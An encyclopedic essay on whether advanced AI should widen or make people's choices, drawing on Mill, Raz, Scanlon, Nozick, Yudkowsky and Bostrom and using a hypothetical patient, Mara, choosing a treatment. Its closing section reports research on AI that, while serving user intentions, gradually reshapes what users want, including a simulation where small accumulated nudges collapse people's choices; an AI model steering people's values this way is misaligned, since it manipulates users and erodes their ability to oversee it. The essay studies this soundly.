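# Human agency under advanced AI: should AI widen people's choices or make them?

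## What human agency is, and how AI can add to it or take its place

Human agency is the ability of a person or a group to form aims, choose among options and affect what happens by choosing. People exercise it when they pick a career, vote, refuse an operation or decide what to cook. AI systems already make some of these choices for people and open up others, and as they improve they may come to choose better or faster than the people who use them. People therefore disagree about whether AI should widen their choices or make them, and about what they lose, if anything, when an AI chooses well for them. Most of the ideas in this dispute predate AI and come from moral and political philosophy.

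### Agency and autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. On the standard philosophical conception, which Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson developed in the 1950s and 1960s, to act is fundamentally to do something intentionally, typically for a reason. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, you have acted, because you meant to turn on the light. You also alerted the burglar, but you did not choose to. The dispute about AI concerns the effects people choose to bring about, which are only some of the effects they have.

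Agency also comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break it into capacities that a system can have more or less of: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has several of these to a small degree. People have far more, and can also reflect on themselves and plan jointly with others. An AI can therefore have enough agency to take over a human task without having anything like a human mind. A person can also lose part of their agency and keep the rest, for instance by still approving plans but no longer making any.

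Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons, rather than by manipulation or another's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which is the ability to act, because autonomy concerns whether the desires behind an action are independent and authentic. Smokers who cannot stop may be autonomous in general but lack autonomy about cigarettes. A person can also exercise agency without autonomy. Someone manipulated by a salesman into buying a house has still formed an aim, compared houses and bought one, but the manipulation has undermined their autonomy. A persuasive AI could do the same to its users even if they formally made every decision themselves.

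What makes a value or a reason "one's own" is contested, and there are three main families of answer:

- Procedural accounts look at whether the person has reflected on their motives, or could, and stands by them, whatever those motives happen to be.
- Substantive accounts add a condition on content, such as that nobody can autonomously prefer servitude, or that an autonomous person must have some self-respect.
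- Relational accounts look to the person's social relationships and conditions, either as causes that build up or stunt the capacity for autonomy or as part of what autonomy consists in.

These accounts overlap, since a relational account can itself be procedural or substantive. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, describes the relational project as an attempt to distinguish social phenomena that help people's agency from those that hinder it.

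The best-known test case is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses at length. She willingly buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and tends not to form interests of her own. If wholeheartedly endorsing one's motives is enough for autonomy, she seems to be autonomous. Many feminist philosophers resist that conclusion, because a society that expects women to serve may have produced her willingness. The same disagreement arises if a well-informed AI assistant takes the husband's place. A user who gladly defers to it on everything passes the procedural test of endorsing their own motives, but may fail other tests of autonomy.

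A person might autonomously choose a life in which somebody else makes all their later decisions. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall distinguishes such a life from an autonomous one, in which the person continues to make their own decisions. He takes ongoing autonomy to be the kind that contributes to well-being, but allows that people can bind themselves in many ways, including by marriage, and remain autonomous.

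### Options and outcomes

We can't measure agency by counting options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that governing oneself does not guarantee having more of them. Wall does hold that a person needs some options, and he takes from Joseph Raz the example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed him and nobody is interfering with him, yet he cannot lead his life on his own terms, because he has only trivial choices left.

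Past that point, more options are not always better. People use their agency to close off options, as when they marry, and this would be a setback under a rule of keeping as many options open as possible. Other options tempt people away from plans they care about. Wall's extreme example is the sirens' song, which nobody who hears it can resist; adding it to a sailor's choices does not increase his autonomy. So the quality of the options matters as well as their number, and Wall uses "quality" to mean both whether the person sees them as worth pursuing and whether they really are. Whether an AI helps a renter by finding four hundred flats instead of forty therefore depends on how good the flats are and whether the renter would want them.

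Agency also differs from power over outcomes. Agency requires some link between choice and result, but the link can be slight. A voter, for example, has agency but very little power. Computer scientists use "empowerment" for a narrower quantity, the amount of information an agent's actions carry about the states that follow. Getting the result one wants doesn't show that one controlled it, either. Wall, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, imagines someone who never has a choice to make but always gets what they would have chosen, because they would have chosen it. He judges that such a life lacks something even if the person likes it. He also imagines someone who deliberates, picks the best option, and then learns that it was the only one available. That person would feel that the choice had lacked something.

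One could reply that the person in the first story has indirect control, because their preferences still determine what happens. Wall's conclusion depends on a judgment about the case, and readers who do not share that judgment will object less to an AI that acts on accurate predictions.

### People and groups

Groups, like individuals, can have agency. Chai and Railton observe that a corporation can outlive its members, own property that belongs to none of them, and pay a fine for its misconduct. When people in a region demand self-rule, they claim that nobody else has authority over the group's affairs unless the group grants it, which is roughly what an individual claims when she tells others to keep out of her affairs.

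According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy, a person's authority over herself differs from political authority in one respect. Anyone can coherently reject political authority, but only the agent can initiate her own actions, so she has to treat her own judgment as authoritative, even if all she judges is that she should follow someone's advice. Taking an AI's advice therefore does not by itself end a person's agency. But her authority over her own motives can become a formality, like that of a president who signs whatever the army puts in front of him.

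Individual and collective agency can move in opposite directions. Every family in a town might gain a wide choice of AI tutors while the town loses any say over what its children learn. The families would be choosing separately, without making any decision as a town. Adding up individual gains therefore cannot show whether a community has kept control of its affairs.

### Final and instrumental value

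Something has instrumental value if it is good because of what it brings about, and final value if it is good in itself, or, as *A Distinction in Value* (1999) puts it, valuable as an end. Money is the usual example of a thing with only instrumental value. If agency also has only instrumental value, the case for preserving it weakens whenever an AI can bring about better results. If agency has final value, people lose something when an AI chooses for them, even if the AI gets everything right, although the loss might be small and other goods might outweigh it. Agency could have both kinds of value.

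Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the distinction between valuing a thing for its own sake and valuing it as a means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which concerns where a thing's value comes from. Choosing could be worth having for its own sake and still owe that worth to something outside the chooser's mind, such as a real outcome that depends on the choice. In that case, an AI could not make up for the loss of real choices by giving people pretend ones that felt the same.

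People who think agency has more than instrumental value also disagree about what sort of good it is. John Stuart Mill treated it as one element of well-being, and Wall likewise assumes that autonomy is one of several goods that make a person's own life go better. Others hold that autonomy deserves respect whether or not it benefits anyone. On this view, for example, a doctor must accept a patient's autonomous refusal of life-saving treatment even if the treatment would clearly be in the patient's interest. In his 1984 lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen treated well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Defenders of any of these positions have to explain why anyone should value the capacity to choose when people use it to harm themselves, or when predictable biases distort their reasoning.

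### Four things an AI can do to a choice

An AI can give a person a new option, inform them, steer them or decide for them. A driverless car gives a new option to someone who cannot drive. A system that explains a contract in plain language informs the person deciding whether to sign. Their options are the same, but they understand them better. Steering means making a person more likely to choose one option by some means other than giving them reasons to weigh, such as putting it at the top of a list, preselecting it, or flattering a user who leans towards it. Chai and Railton describe a simple case of deciding, in which a user asks an AI agent to get a cinema ticket for a given evening. The agent looks up showtimes and reviews, considers what it has learned of the user's tastes, and buys a ticket.

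An AI expands choice when it adds options, understanding or means and the person still decides. It replaces a choice when it decides something the person would otherwise have decided, even if the result suits them. Steering a person's choice fits neither description neatly, because the person still chooses but may no longer be acting on their own reasons. Steering is also hard to avoid when an AI is helping in other ways, since any explanation has to put something first.

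Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy identifies it by the justification for interfering, whether the interference is with what someone does or with what they know. An AI that withholds a frightening statistic to spare a user who wants to hear it is therefore paternalistic, even though it has made no choice for the user. Delegation, by contrast, is a person's own decision to let someone or something else decide, within limits the person sets.

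The same AI system can replace a person's choices at one level and expand them at another. A system that books travel replaces a dozen small choices, such as the airline, the seat and the hotel. It also frees up an evening for its user, and perhaps makes possible a trip they would never have organised themselves. Similarly, a passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination and the car settles everything in between. As Chai and Railton remark, it would be no use as a taxi if passengers had to specify every action themselves. Asking whether a system expands or replaces choice therefore makes little sense without specifying which choice.

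Handing small choices to an AI to save time is not always a good exchange. Chai and Railton, who include reservations among the chores that AI assistants may take on, warn that users might lose skills or never develop them, and might begin to doubt that they are in a position to question the assistant. People also differ over which choices are small. For some travellers, planning the route is a large part of the reason to go. Small choices can also determine larger ones, as when a system that always books the cheapest hotel determines which part of a city its user will get to know. The time saved adds to a person's agency only if they still have larger matters to decide.

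### Mara's choice

Suppose Mara is ill and must choose between a treatment that would lengthen her life and one that would let her keep working. System A explains the two treatments, answers her questions and leaves the decision to her. System B predicts, from years of her messages and past decisions, what she would choose on reflection, and arranges that treatment. If the prediction is right and Mara would have chosen the same treatment with System A, then any difference in how well the two systems treat her must lie in how the decision was made.

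With System B, Mara is much like the person Wall describes, who gets what they would have chosen without ever choosing. System A raises a concern too, because whether it opens with survival figures or with a description of her working week could sway her decision.

"What she would choose on reflection" is also ambiguous. It could mean what Mara would choose after reflecting as she actually would, fears and mistakes included, or what a calmer and more rational Mara would choose. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition face the same problem when they ground obligations in hypothetical reflection, because the more they idealise the person reflecting, the less the actual person decides. There may also be no correct answer for Mara to find. Wall assumes, following Robert Nozick, that some valuable options have no determinate ranking, and extra years of life and years of work could well be such options.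 System B might still correctly forecast which treatment Mara would choose, but its forecast would not show that this treatment was better for her. On Wall's view, choosing between such options is also one way people make their lives their own.

The example leaves open whether Mara asked System B to decide. Five views of how AI should treat human choice give different verdicts on her case:

- On the view that choosing is good in itself, Mara loses something under System B even if it picks exactly what she would have picked.
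- On the view that human choice is a safeguard, Mara should decide because System B may have misread her, and her decision is a chance to catch the mistake.
- On the view that a benevolent AI ruler would still leave people unfree, Mara is under domination if System B can interfere with her choices at will, however well it treats her.
- On the view that AI should decide where it decides better, System B should arrange the treatment if it is more likely than Mara to pick the right one.
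- On the view that handing over a choice can be an act of agency, Mara exercises hers through System B if she asked it to decide, within limits that she set.

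## The view that choosing for oneself is good in itself

People who hold that choosing is good in itself agree that Mara loses something under System B, but they disagree about what. An AI could give her back, in another form, some of the things they say she loses. Their case is clearest if we assume that System B never makes mistakes, has no self-interest and cannot abuse its position.

### Choosing as exercise

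In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gives three reasons not to follow custom blindly. The experience behind a custom may have been too narrow or misinterpreted. Even if it was interpreted correctly, the custom may not suit a particular person. And even if the custom is good and suits him, following it only because it is the custom does not develop him. Mill thought that people exercise perception, judgment and moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use.

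The first two reasons don't count against System B, because it can draw on more experience than any custom embodies and it fits its choice to Mara. The third still applies. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the ability to imitate, whereas someone who chooses his own has to observe, foresee, weigh his options, and stick to his decision. Mill conceded that a person might stay on a good path and out of harm's way without doing any of this, but he doubted that the person's worth as a human being would be as great.

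Mill imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the half-developed people of his own day for them, which shows that he did not value people for what they produce. The passage gives no reason to keep machines from doing this work, though, because he was objecting to the replacement of the people themselves.

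A problem for the argument from exercise is that people can exercise these qualities elsewhere. Mara could train her judgment on chess, or on practice cases that System B sets for her and that affect nobody. Mill partly answers this by saying that people exercise these qualities in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. It is hard to see how anyone could practise holding firm to a difficult decision if they never had to make one. The reply is less convincing for observation and reasoning, which people practise on puzzles. Mill's argument therefore supports leaving people a good share of real decisions, without showing which ones.

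Mill also wanted people's desires to be their own. He wrote that people who always ask what is usual for someone in their position end up inclined only toward what is usual. Something similar could happen under a predictive AI. System B forecasts Mara's choices from her past decisions. After twenty years of deciding for her, it would base its forecasts largely on its own decisions, and there might no longer be much of a fact about what she would have chosen without it.

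### Being the author of one's life

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) considers autonomy across a whole life. Colburn cites Raz as the leading proponent of autonomy as an ideal of self-creation, in which a person is part author of her own life, though parents, luck and other people also shape much of it. For Raz, whether a life is autonomous depends on how it came about, not what it contains, so two lives could match event for event and only one of them be autonomous. On this view, Mara can lose something under System B even though it delivers the same treatment.

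Raz sets three conditions for an autonomous life: the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. The man in the pit lacks an adequate range of options. So does the woman in another of Raz's examples, who shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her, because every decision she makes is about staying alive. An AI that manipulated Mara would violate the third condition. System B could leave all three conditions in place and still keep her from living autonomously, because she also has to use her abilities and options, and it acts before she can. Raz thought people can have good reason to accept someone else's authority on some matters, so he would not have objected to every decision an AI made for her.

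Raz also thought autonomy valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. Choosing a cruel life freely does not make it any better, so an AI need not keep bad options open for their own sake. But Raz objected to coercing people out of bad options, because coercion invades their autonomy in other matters too.

Once a defender of autonomy concedes that much, a critic can ask why self-rule matters more than right rule, or "orthonomy", which some philosophers have proposed as a better ideal. By that standard, an AI that always picked correctly would seem to be the perfect ruler of Mara's life. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* accepts that self-rule without any standards is a mistaken ideal, but holds that people govern themselves by having the rational capabilities to govern themselves well. If that is right, System A gives Mara something when it helps her see why one treatment suits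 her better, and System B cannot give her that by choosing correctly for her.

### Making a difference to what happens

In "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987), Thomas Hurka tried to derive the value of autonomy from the value of agency, which he understood as intentionally making a causal difference to the world. Someone who does a thing because it is her only option makes one thing happen. If she picks it from ten options, she also knowingly rules out the other nine, so she intentionally determines more facts about the world. Under System A, Mara determines both that she will keep working and that she gives up the extra time, while under System B she determines neither.

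The obvious objection is that this account makes agency too easy to gain. Choosing one brand of cereal over nine others adds little to a person's agency, so the account should give more weight to options that differ in important respects. It also favours some uses of AI. If what matters is how much of the world a person intentionally determines, then someone who sets a dozen AI agents to work on a project she has designed may have more agency than she would have had alone.

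Amartya Sen's capability approach is also about the options a person turns down. Sen calls the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life, "functionings". A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings she could achieve. A person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but only the one fasting could have eaten more. Suppose a person chooses *x* from a set of options *S*. If *x* is the best option, an economist who values *S* by its best member has to say that removing all the others leaves the person no worse off. Sen rejected this as a general rule, because doing *x* when one could have done something else can be different from, and better than, doing *x* with no alternative.

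System B shrinks Mara's capability if it books one treatment and she cannot undo the booking, because she has then lost the other treatment. If she can easily cancel, her capability stays roughly the same. The capability approach therefore gives a clear reason to object to an AI that closes off options, but a weaker reason to object to one that acts before the person chooses and leaves the options open.

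Discussions of this view often cite Robert Nozick's experience machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe it was all real. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and suggested three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't any particular sort of person. Third, we want contact with a reality that people did not make. If people are right to refuse, experience is not all that matters, and pretend choices could not replace real ones.

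Nozick's experience machine thought experiment does not show that choosing matters, because its customers do choose. They pick their experiences from a large library, and come out of the tank every two years to pick the next two years' worth. But they don't actually do the things they experience. If an AI made all of a person's decisions, she could still have real friends, hold a real job and raise real children, so someone can refuse the tank without objecting to that life. People might also refuse the tank because they distrust the machine or are attached to the lives they already have.

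Nozick's less famous "result machine," which produces in the world whatever result you would have produced, is closer to System B. He remarked that the most disturbing thing about all these machines is that they live our lives for us. This is the objection defenders of choice want to make, but Nozick does not argue for it, so his remark will not persuade readers who don't already find the machines disturbing.

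### Scanlon's reasons for wanting a choice

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks why a person would want an outcome to depend on how she responds when presented with the alternatives. He finds three kinds of reason, and an AI that can choose well weakens some of them much more than others.

The first reason is instrumental. People want to order their own food in a restaurant because they are good at predicting what they will enjoy. The strength of this reason depends on the conditions, such as whether they are drunk or trying to show off their French, and on who else could order. When Scanlon goes to an exotic restaurant with more sophisticated friends, he may get a meal he likes better if one of them orders for him. An AI that knew his tastes could do the same. As AI improves, this reason for choosing weakens, and in many areas it becomes a reason to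 let the AI choose.

Scanlon calls the second kind of value "demonstrative". He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would probably like it better if she chose it. The present means something because it reflects his feelings, his memory of what she likes and the time he was willing to spend. If an AI picked out the same necklace he would have chosen, the necklace would not show any of those things. Scanlon feels the same way about the furniture in his apartment and even about his lectures, though he grants that a talented graduate student might write better ones. He feels it more strongly about what career to follow and how to live. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), he renames this value "representational".

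This is the clearest case of something an AI cannot supply by supplying the outcome, because what Scanlon wants depends partly on where the outcome came from. The view needs no special metaphysics of free will, since Scanlon thinks it is enough for choices to connect in the right way with a person's actual psychology, even if heredity and environment caused that psychology. The person also doesn't have to choose especially well, because a slightly misjudged present can show more affection than a perfect one that somebody else picked.

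The third kind is symbolic. Where people normally make a certain sort of choice for themselves, not being allowed to make it marks a person as less than competent. Teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers choose their clothes, whatever the clothes are like. In medicine, the two more familiar reasons for giving patients a choice are that they usually know their own interests best and that by choosing they make their lives their own. *The concise argument*, an editorial in the Journal of Medical Ethics, presents Tom Walker's case for adding symbolic value as a third reason. A patient who intends to let her doctor pick between two similar antibiotics may still want the doctor to ask her.

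Symbolic value is the most easily lost of the three under advanced AI. If everybody lets an AI choose their medicines, people can't infer anything about Mara's competence from the fact that she does too. But if hospitals let AI overrule only elderly patients, that could be a severe insult to them. So the symbolic harm depends less on how many choices people hand over than on whether everyone hands over the same ones.

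All three values can also be negative. Scanlon would sometimes prefer not to decide whether a job goes to his friend or to a stranger, because he does not want the result to look like a judgment of either of them. A much worse case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Scanlon says it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because the result could not then have seemed to show that she loved one child more. On this account, people would be better off if an AI took some choices away from them.

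Scanlon's distinctions also help with the question of which choices those are. He thinks legal paternalism is likely to seem justified when:

- people who choose wrongly stand to lose a great deal,
- the circumstances make them poor at avoiding that loss,
- they lose little demonstrative value by not choosing,
- the tendency to choose wrongly is so widespread that the law does not brand any group as inferior.

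He regards the freedom not to wear a seat belt as trivial but admits that others disagree. Mara's choice fails at least the third condition, because the treatment she picks expresses what she cares about most. It is also unclear whether either option would be a mistake.

Legislators do not know how much each person values a given choice, so laws have to rely on a rough view of how much most people value it. A personal AI might have this information about its user. It could leave Scanlon to choose an anniversary present and choose his insurance for him. But Scanlon points out that people also differ in how much they value deciding whether to have a choice. An AI that decided which choices were worth leaving to them would be making a decision that many of them would want to make themselves.

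### Help from a much stronger mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, discussed these questions in a series of blog posts on what a good future would be like. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he asks how much a far more intelligent helper can do for people before they stop steering their own lives. A human helper cannot use every link between a person's actions and their results, so the person always has something left to do, but a superintelligent helper might leave nothing. Even if it did less, it might be so reliable that people stopped trying, as some children of very rich parents do.

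In Yudkowsky's main example, an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and leaves. Although you earned 99.975% of the money, you would have ended up with the same amount by doing nothing, because the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. A second AI gives everyone $1,000,000, and you earn $999,750 on top of it. He suggests that the second AI helped you more but constrained you less.

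If *e* is what you would earn by your own efforts, you end up with $1,000,000 or *e*, whichever is larger, under the first AI, and $1,000,000 + *e* under the second. Under the first, working harder makes no difference to your final wealth until your own earnings pass $1,000,000, while under the second every dollar you earn adds a dollar.

Yudkowsky recognises that this makes the AI's job awkward, because your complaint about the $250 depends on how the AI arrived at the figure. You would not mind getting $250 if that were all the AI could ever give. He thinks people sometimes care about how they get something as well as what they get. If an AI cured cancer, he would not care who had cured it, but he does care whether he earns his million. Some readers who commented on the post were not persuaded. One proposed a simpler test: ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard.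 This keeps Yudkowsky's verdict without requiring anyone to examine the AI's reasoning. Another pointed out that your actions still matter in the first case if you care how you come by the money, because in one future you earn it and in the other you sit idle.

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the same comments whether two people in identical brain states could really be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said they could, in his sense of the word, if, for instance, one man loved a real woman and the other loved a puppet with no feelings. Someone who thinks only experience matters will not accept this, and will see no loss in either of the two AIs. A third commenter suggested that the wish not to be steered evolved because most of the agents who tried to steer our ancestors were out for themselves, and people who did not resist would have ended up working for them. If so, the wish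 might be a defence against exploiters that misfires when the helper is benevolent. But an evolutionary origin does not show that the wish is mistaken, since parents' love for their children presumably has one too.

Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should improve the rules of the world and then stop intervening. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it. Gravity is likewise predictable, so people can learn how it works and build aeroplanes. If the rules were better and nobody bent them for particular people, everyone would be free to make their own way. The drawback is that the AI would not stop someone from making a bad mistake unless the rules already covered it. Yudkowsky proposed this as a minimum that any other solution should match, not as the best possible arrangement.

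Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people live for about four hundred years in health and plenty, while artificial superintelligences called Minds run their ships and cities. When people want something, they ask a Mind, which gets it for them. Their games are extremely complicated but have no lasting consequences. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Minds have taken over the role of main character. He compares them to the lion Aslan in the Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four children who are supposed to be the heroes contribute little. He does not think it helps to give people small jobs that a Mind could do better in a moment.

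This is a different loss from Mara's. She could choose her treatment in the Culture, and billions of people today choose theirs without being main characters in anything larger than their own lives. Yudkowsky is concerned with humanity's part in deciding what happens to it. He appeals largely to preference, asking readers which future they would like if both offered the same health and wealth. He identifies no error made by readers who would be happy to live alongside the Minds.

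### Achievement and purpose

In 2016 Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to an AI called AlphaGo. He announced his retirement three years later, saying that he could not be at the top even if he became number one. Some philosophers call what he describes an "achievement gap". An achievement is greater when the result is more valuable, when the person's own actions did more to produce it, when it took more effort and when the person took it on voluntarily. AI can reduce the human share in a result without making the result less valuable. If an algorithm designs a car and people assemble it, the car may be better than any that human engineers could have designed, but the people have achieved less than those engineers would have.

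However, people can make choices without achieving much, and the reverse is also possible. An executive who picks one of five finished designs has made a decision but hardly achieved anything, while workers who assemble a difficult machine to an AI's plan may have achieved something without deciding anything. The achievement gap is therefore a reason to leave people hard work as well as decisions, and an AI could create such a gap even if it consulted its users on everything. The gap also doesn't imply that people will achieve less overall. AI can let people take on projects they could not have attempted before, and almost all Go players enjoyed the game without ever being the best at it.

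In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a world in which AI has solved every practical problem and no practical purpose needs human effort. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people no longer have jobs, from deep redundancy, in which almost anything they might do for themselves is pointless too. Tiny robots could keep their bodies fit while they slept, and direct editing of their brains could teach them languages without study. People can respond to shallow redundancy by developing a culture of leisure. Deep redundancy is harder to respond to, because studying a language for its benefits makes little sense if an AI could install it overnight.

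Bostrom is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He says AI could set people challenges that engaged all their abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose". He also suggests that lives full of beauty and pleasure might make up for some lack of meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value, and Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would fail this test. He replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that should not be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other, which we would need to know to judge whether the pleasures of utopia make up for the lost meaning.

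According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom also considers a "gift of purpose", in which a friend needs you personally to do something. This has the same structure as Scanlon's anniversary present. If your friend wants a song from you, an AI cannot provide it by writing a better one. Such purposes could remain however much AI improves, but only as long as people want things from one another that they do not want from machines.

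### When having a choice is a burden

Gerald Dworkin's "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982) argues that more choice is not always better. Choosing takes time and effort, and it brings responsibility. Before prenatal tests existed, nobody could blame parents for having a child with a genetic condition. Once tests exist, declining one is itself a decision, and others may hold the parents responsible for it. An AI that gives people more options can therefore leave some of them worse off, including some who ignore the new options.

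Dworkin's argument refutes the claim that every additional choice makes a person's life better, but few defenders of choice need that claim. Scanlon cites Dworkin's paper with approval for showing how much the value of choice varies. A more serious challenge is Dworkin's suggestion that being recognised as the kind of creature that can make choices has value in itself, while having the choices does not. An AI could recognise Mara as capable of deciding and still, with her agreement, decide for her. It is harder to see how it could recognise her as capable while regularly deciding for her without asking. So even on Dworkin's more modest view, System B should ask Mara before deciding for her, though it may not have to leave the decision to her.

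### If a machine could repair every mistake

Suppose an AI would fix anything that went wrong. Whether people's choices would then become a kind of play, without real consequences, depends on what the AI fixes. If it steers Mara to the same result whatever she does, her choice makes no difference and she has lost what Raz, Hurka and Yudkowsky each care about. If it only prevents disaster, it works like the first AI in the money example. It stops her results from falling below a certain level, but her choices still make as much difference as ever above that level.

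Demonstrative value does not seem to need irreversible consequences. A present still means something even if the shop will take it back. If medicine could later undo the effects of either treatment, Mara would still be choosing how to spend this year, and her choice would still reflect what matters to her. Being able to undo a choice does make it less serious, however. People who can always start again have less need to exercise the firmness Mill describes, and even less need for courage. Those who value choice partly for its seriousness therefore have some reason to regret a world without permanent mistakes, but that would be a poor argument for letting people die of them.

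### Whether only some cultures value it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy says that attempts to specify what autonomy requires lead people to doubt that it is a value for everyone. The arguments above come mostly from British and American philosophers, and their examples often show individuals choosing careers, furniture and dinners. In many families, Mara would expect to decide with her parents, husband and children, and she might think it selfish to insist on her own view.

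The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related criticism, that the ideal of autonomy neglects social relationships and dependency. Most philosophers of autonomy reply that social ties need not conflict with deciding one's own course. On a relational account, Mara can govern her life by talking things through with her family and giving their needs great weight. If System B arranges the treatment that the family would have agreed on, they lose that conversation and a chance to show what they mean to one another. The relational account does not show that every culture values choice, however. Where a father decides and his daughter has no say, its defenders have to judge that she is missing something, whatever her neighbours think.

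Raz accepted much of the objection. He argued that people in modern societies need autonomy to live well because those societies expect them to choose their own jobs, homes and spouses, and offer few good lives to anyone who cannot. The value of autonomy then depends on social arrangements, which AI might change. In a society organized around AI decision-makers, people might live well without relying on their own choices, and Raz's argument would not show that they were missing anything. Mill's argument would still apply, since they would be leaving their faculties unused. But anyone who uses Raz's argument to defend human choice today also has to explain why people should not build such a society.

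## The view that human choice protects against error, and so is a safety goal

Someone who sees no value in choosing for its own sake can still want Mara to make her own decision. So far we have assumed that System B never makes mistakes. If it can, deciding for herself gives her a chance to catch a mistake before it harms her. People who take this view want AI to preserve human agency for much the same reason that airliners have a second pilot. They count this as a goal of AI safety, alongside preventing accidents and misuse, because an AI, its makers and its users can all be wrong about what is good.

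### How a person's choice catches mistakes

People know things about their own lives that they have never written down. System B works from Mara's messages and past decisions, but she may not have told anyone that her work has begun to bore her. In 1859, Mill also gave this reason for leaving people to run their own affairs. He thought that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. That claim is less safe now, since an AI with years of someone's messages may notice patterns that the person has missed.

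Mara can still be a useful check on System B even if she judges no better than it does, as long as she makes different mistakes. Suppose System B picks the wrong treatment in 5 of 100 cases, and patients who review its choices catch 2 of the 5. If every mistake is equally bad, the reviews help as long as patients wrongly overrule it in fewer than 2 of the other 95 cases. Now suppose System B improves until it is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, and patients still catch the same share of its mistakes, 4 of the 10. The reviews then do more harm than good if patients wrongly overrule it in more than 4 of the other 990.

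This argument weakens for everyday choices as AI gets more accurate, just as Scanlon's instrumental reason for choosing does. It holds up better where a rare AI mistake would do much more harm than many mistaken human vetoes. It also holds up better where one system decides for millions of people, because a single fault could harm all of them at once, whereas people who decide separately tend to make different mistakes.

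Even a correct forecast can go out of date. Illness may change what Mara wants from her remaining years, and a system that learned her values when she was healthy would then be acting on values she no longer holds. A whole society's values can change too. An AI built in 1850 to faithfully enforce the values of the day would have had no reason to let women vote, and might have suppressed the campaigns that later changed people's minds.

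Supporters of the view want to keep options open because someone who finds out that a decision was wrong can correct it only if another option is still available. The United Nations (2026) described a similar problem for governments when it released its scientific panel's first report on AI, warning that they may miss their chance to act if they wait for clear evidence. But keeping options open also has drawbacks. If Mara delays choosing between two treatments so that she can still have either, she may become too ill for both. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely a mistake is, how bad it would be, and whether she would learn anything in the meantime.

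All of this depends on Mara's judgment being at least partly independent of the system she is checking. If System B has spent years influencing what she wants, her approval is much weaker evidence that it chose well.

### Why serving people's intentions may not be enough

That worry is central to *Position* (2024), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML (preprint 2023) in which Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew explicitly propose that AI should preserve human agency. They criticize intent alignment, which means building an AI that tries to do what its user or operator wants. Researchers who pursue it mostly worry about AI that goes against people's intentions, but Mitelut and colleagues think an AI could follow those intentions and still remove people's power to choose and control their goals. They expect this to happen by design, even if the AI tells the truth and seeks no power for itself.

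The argument starts from the fact that human intentions have causes. An AI that advises someone every day influences what that person wants, yet researchers often treat those wants as a fixed input. If the AI's makers judge it by whether users approve of the results, it can do better by learning what users want or by making them want things that are easier to provide. For example, a listener who wants surprising music every week is harder to please than one who is happy with the same playlist. An app built only to please its listeners has no incentive to avoid turning the first kind of listener into the second.

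Mitelut and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. They predict that as AI systems take on harder problems, the best-scoring solutions will reduce human control.

A 2023 simulation illustrated the argument. Simulated people repeatedly chose among four actions that paid off with different probabilities but gave the same reward in the long run, so no way of choosing was better than any other. The value of each action drifted at random. A simulated AI worked out which action was currently best for the person and nudged its value by only 1/200 as much as the random drift. After 10,000 steps, the people would in effect choose only one action. Much the same happened when the AI worked from a fixed record of the person's original values.

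Such a weak push can matter because it accumulates, while random steps mostly cancel out. After 10,000 independent random steps of one unit each, a value has typically moved about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. If an AI also pushes the value 1/200 of a unit in the same direction at every step, those pushes add up to 50 units. The AI's influence is then half as large as the random drift, although nobody would notice it at any single step.

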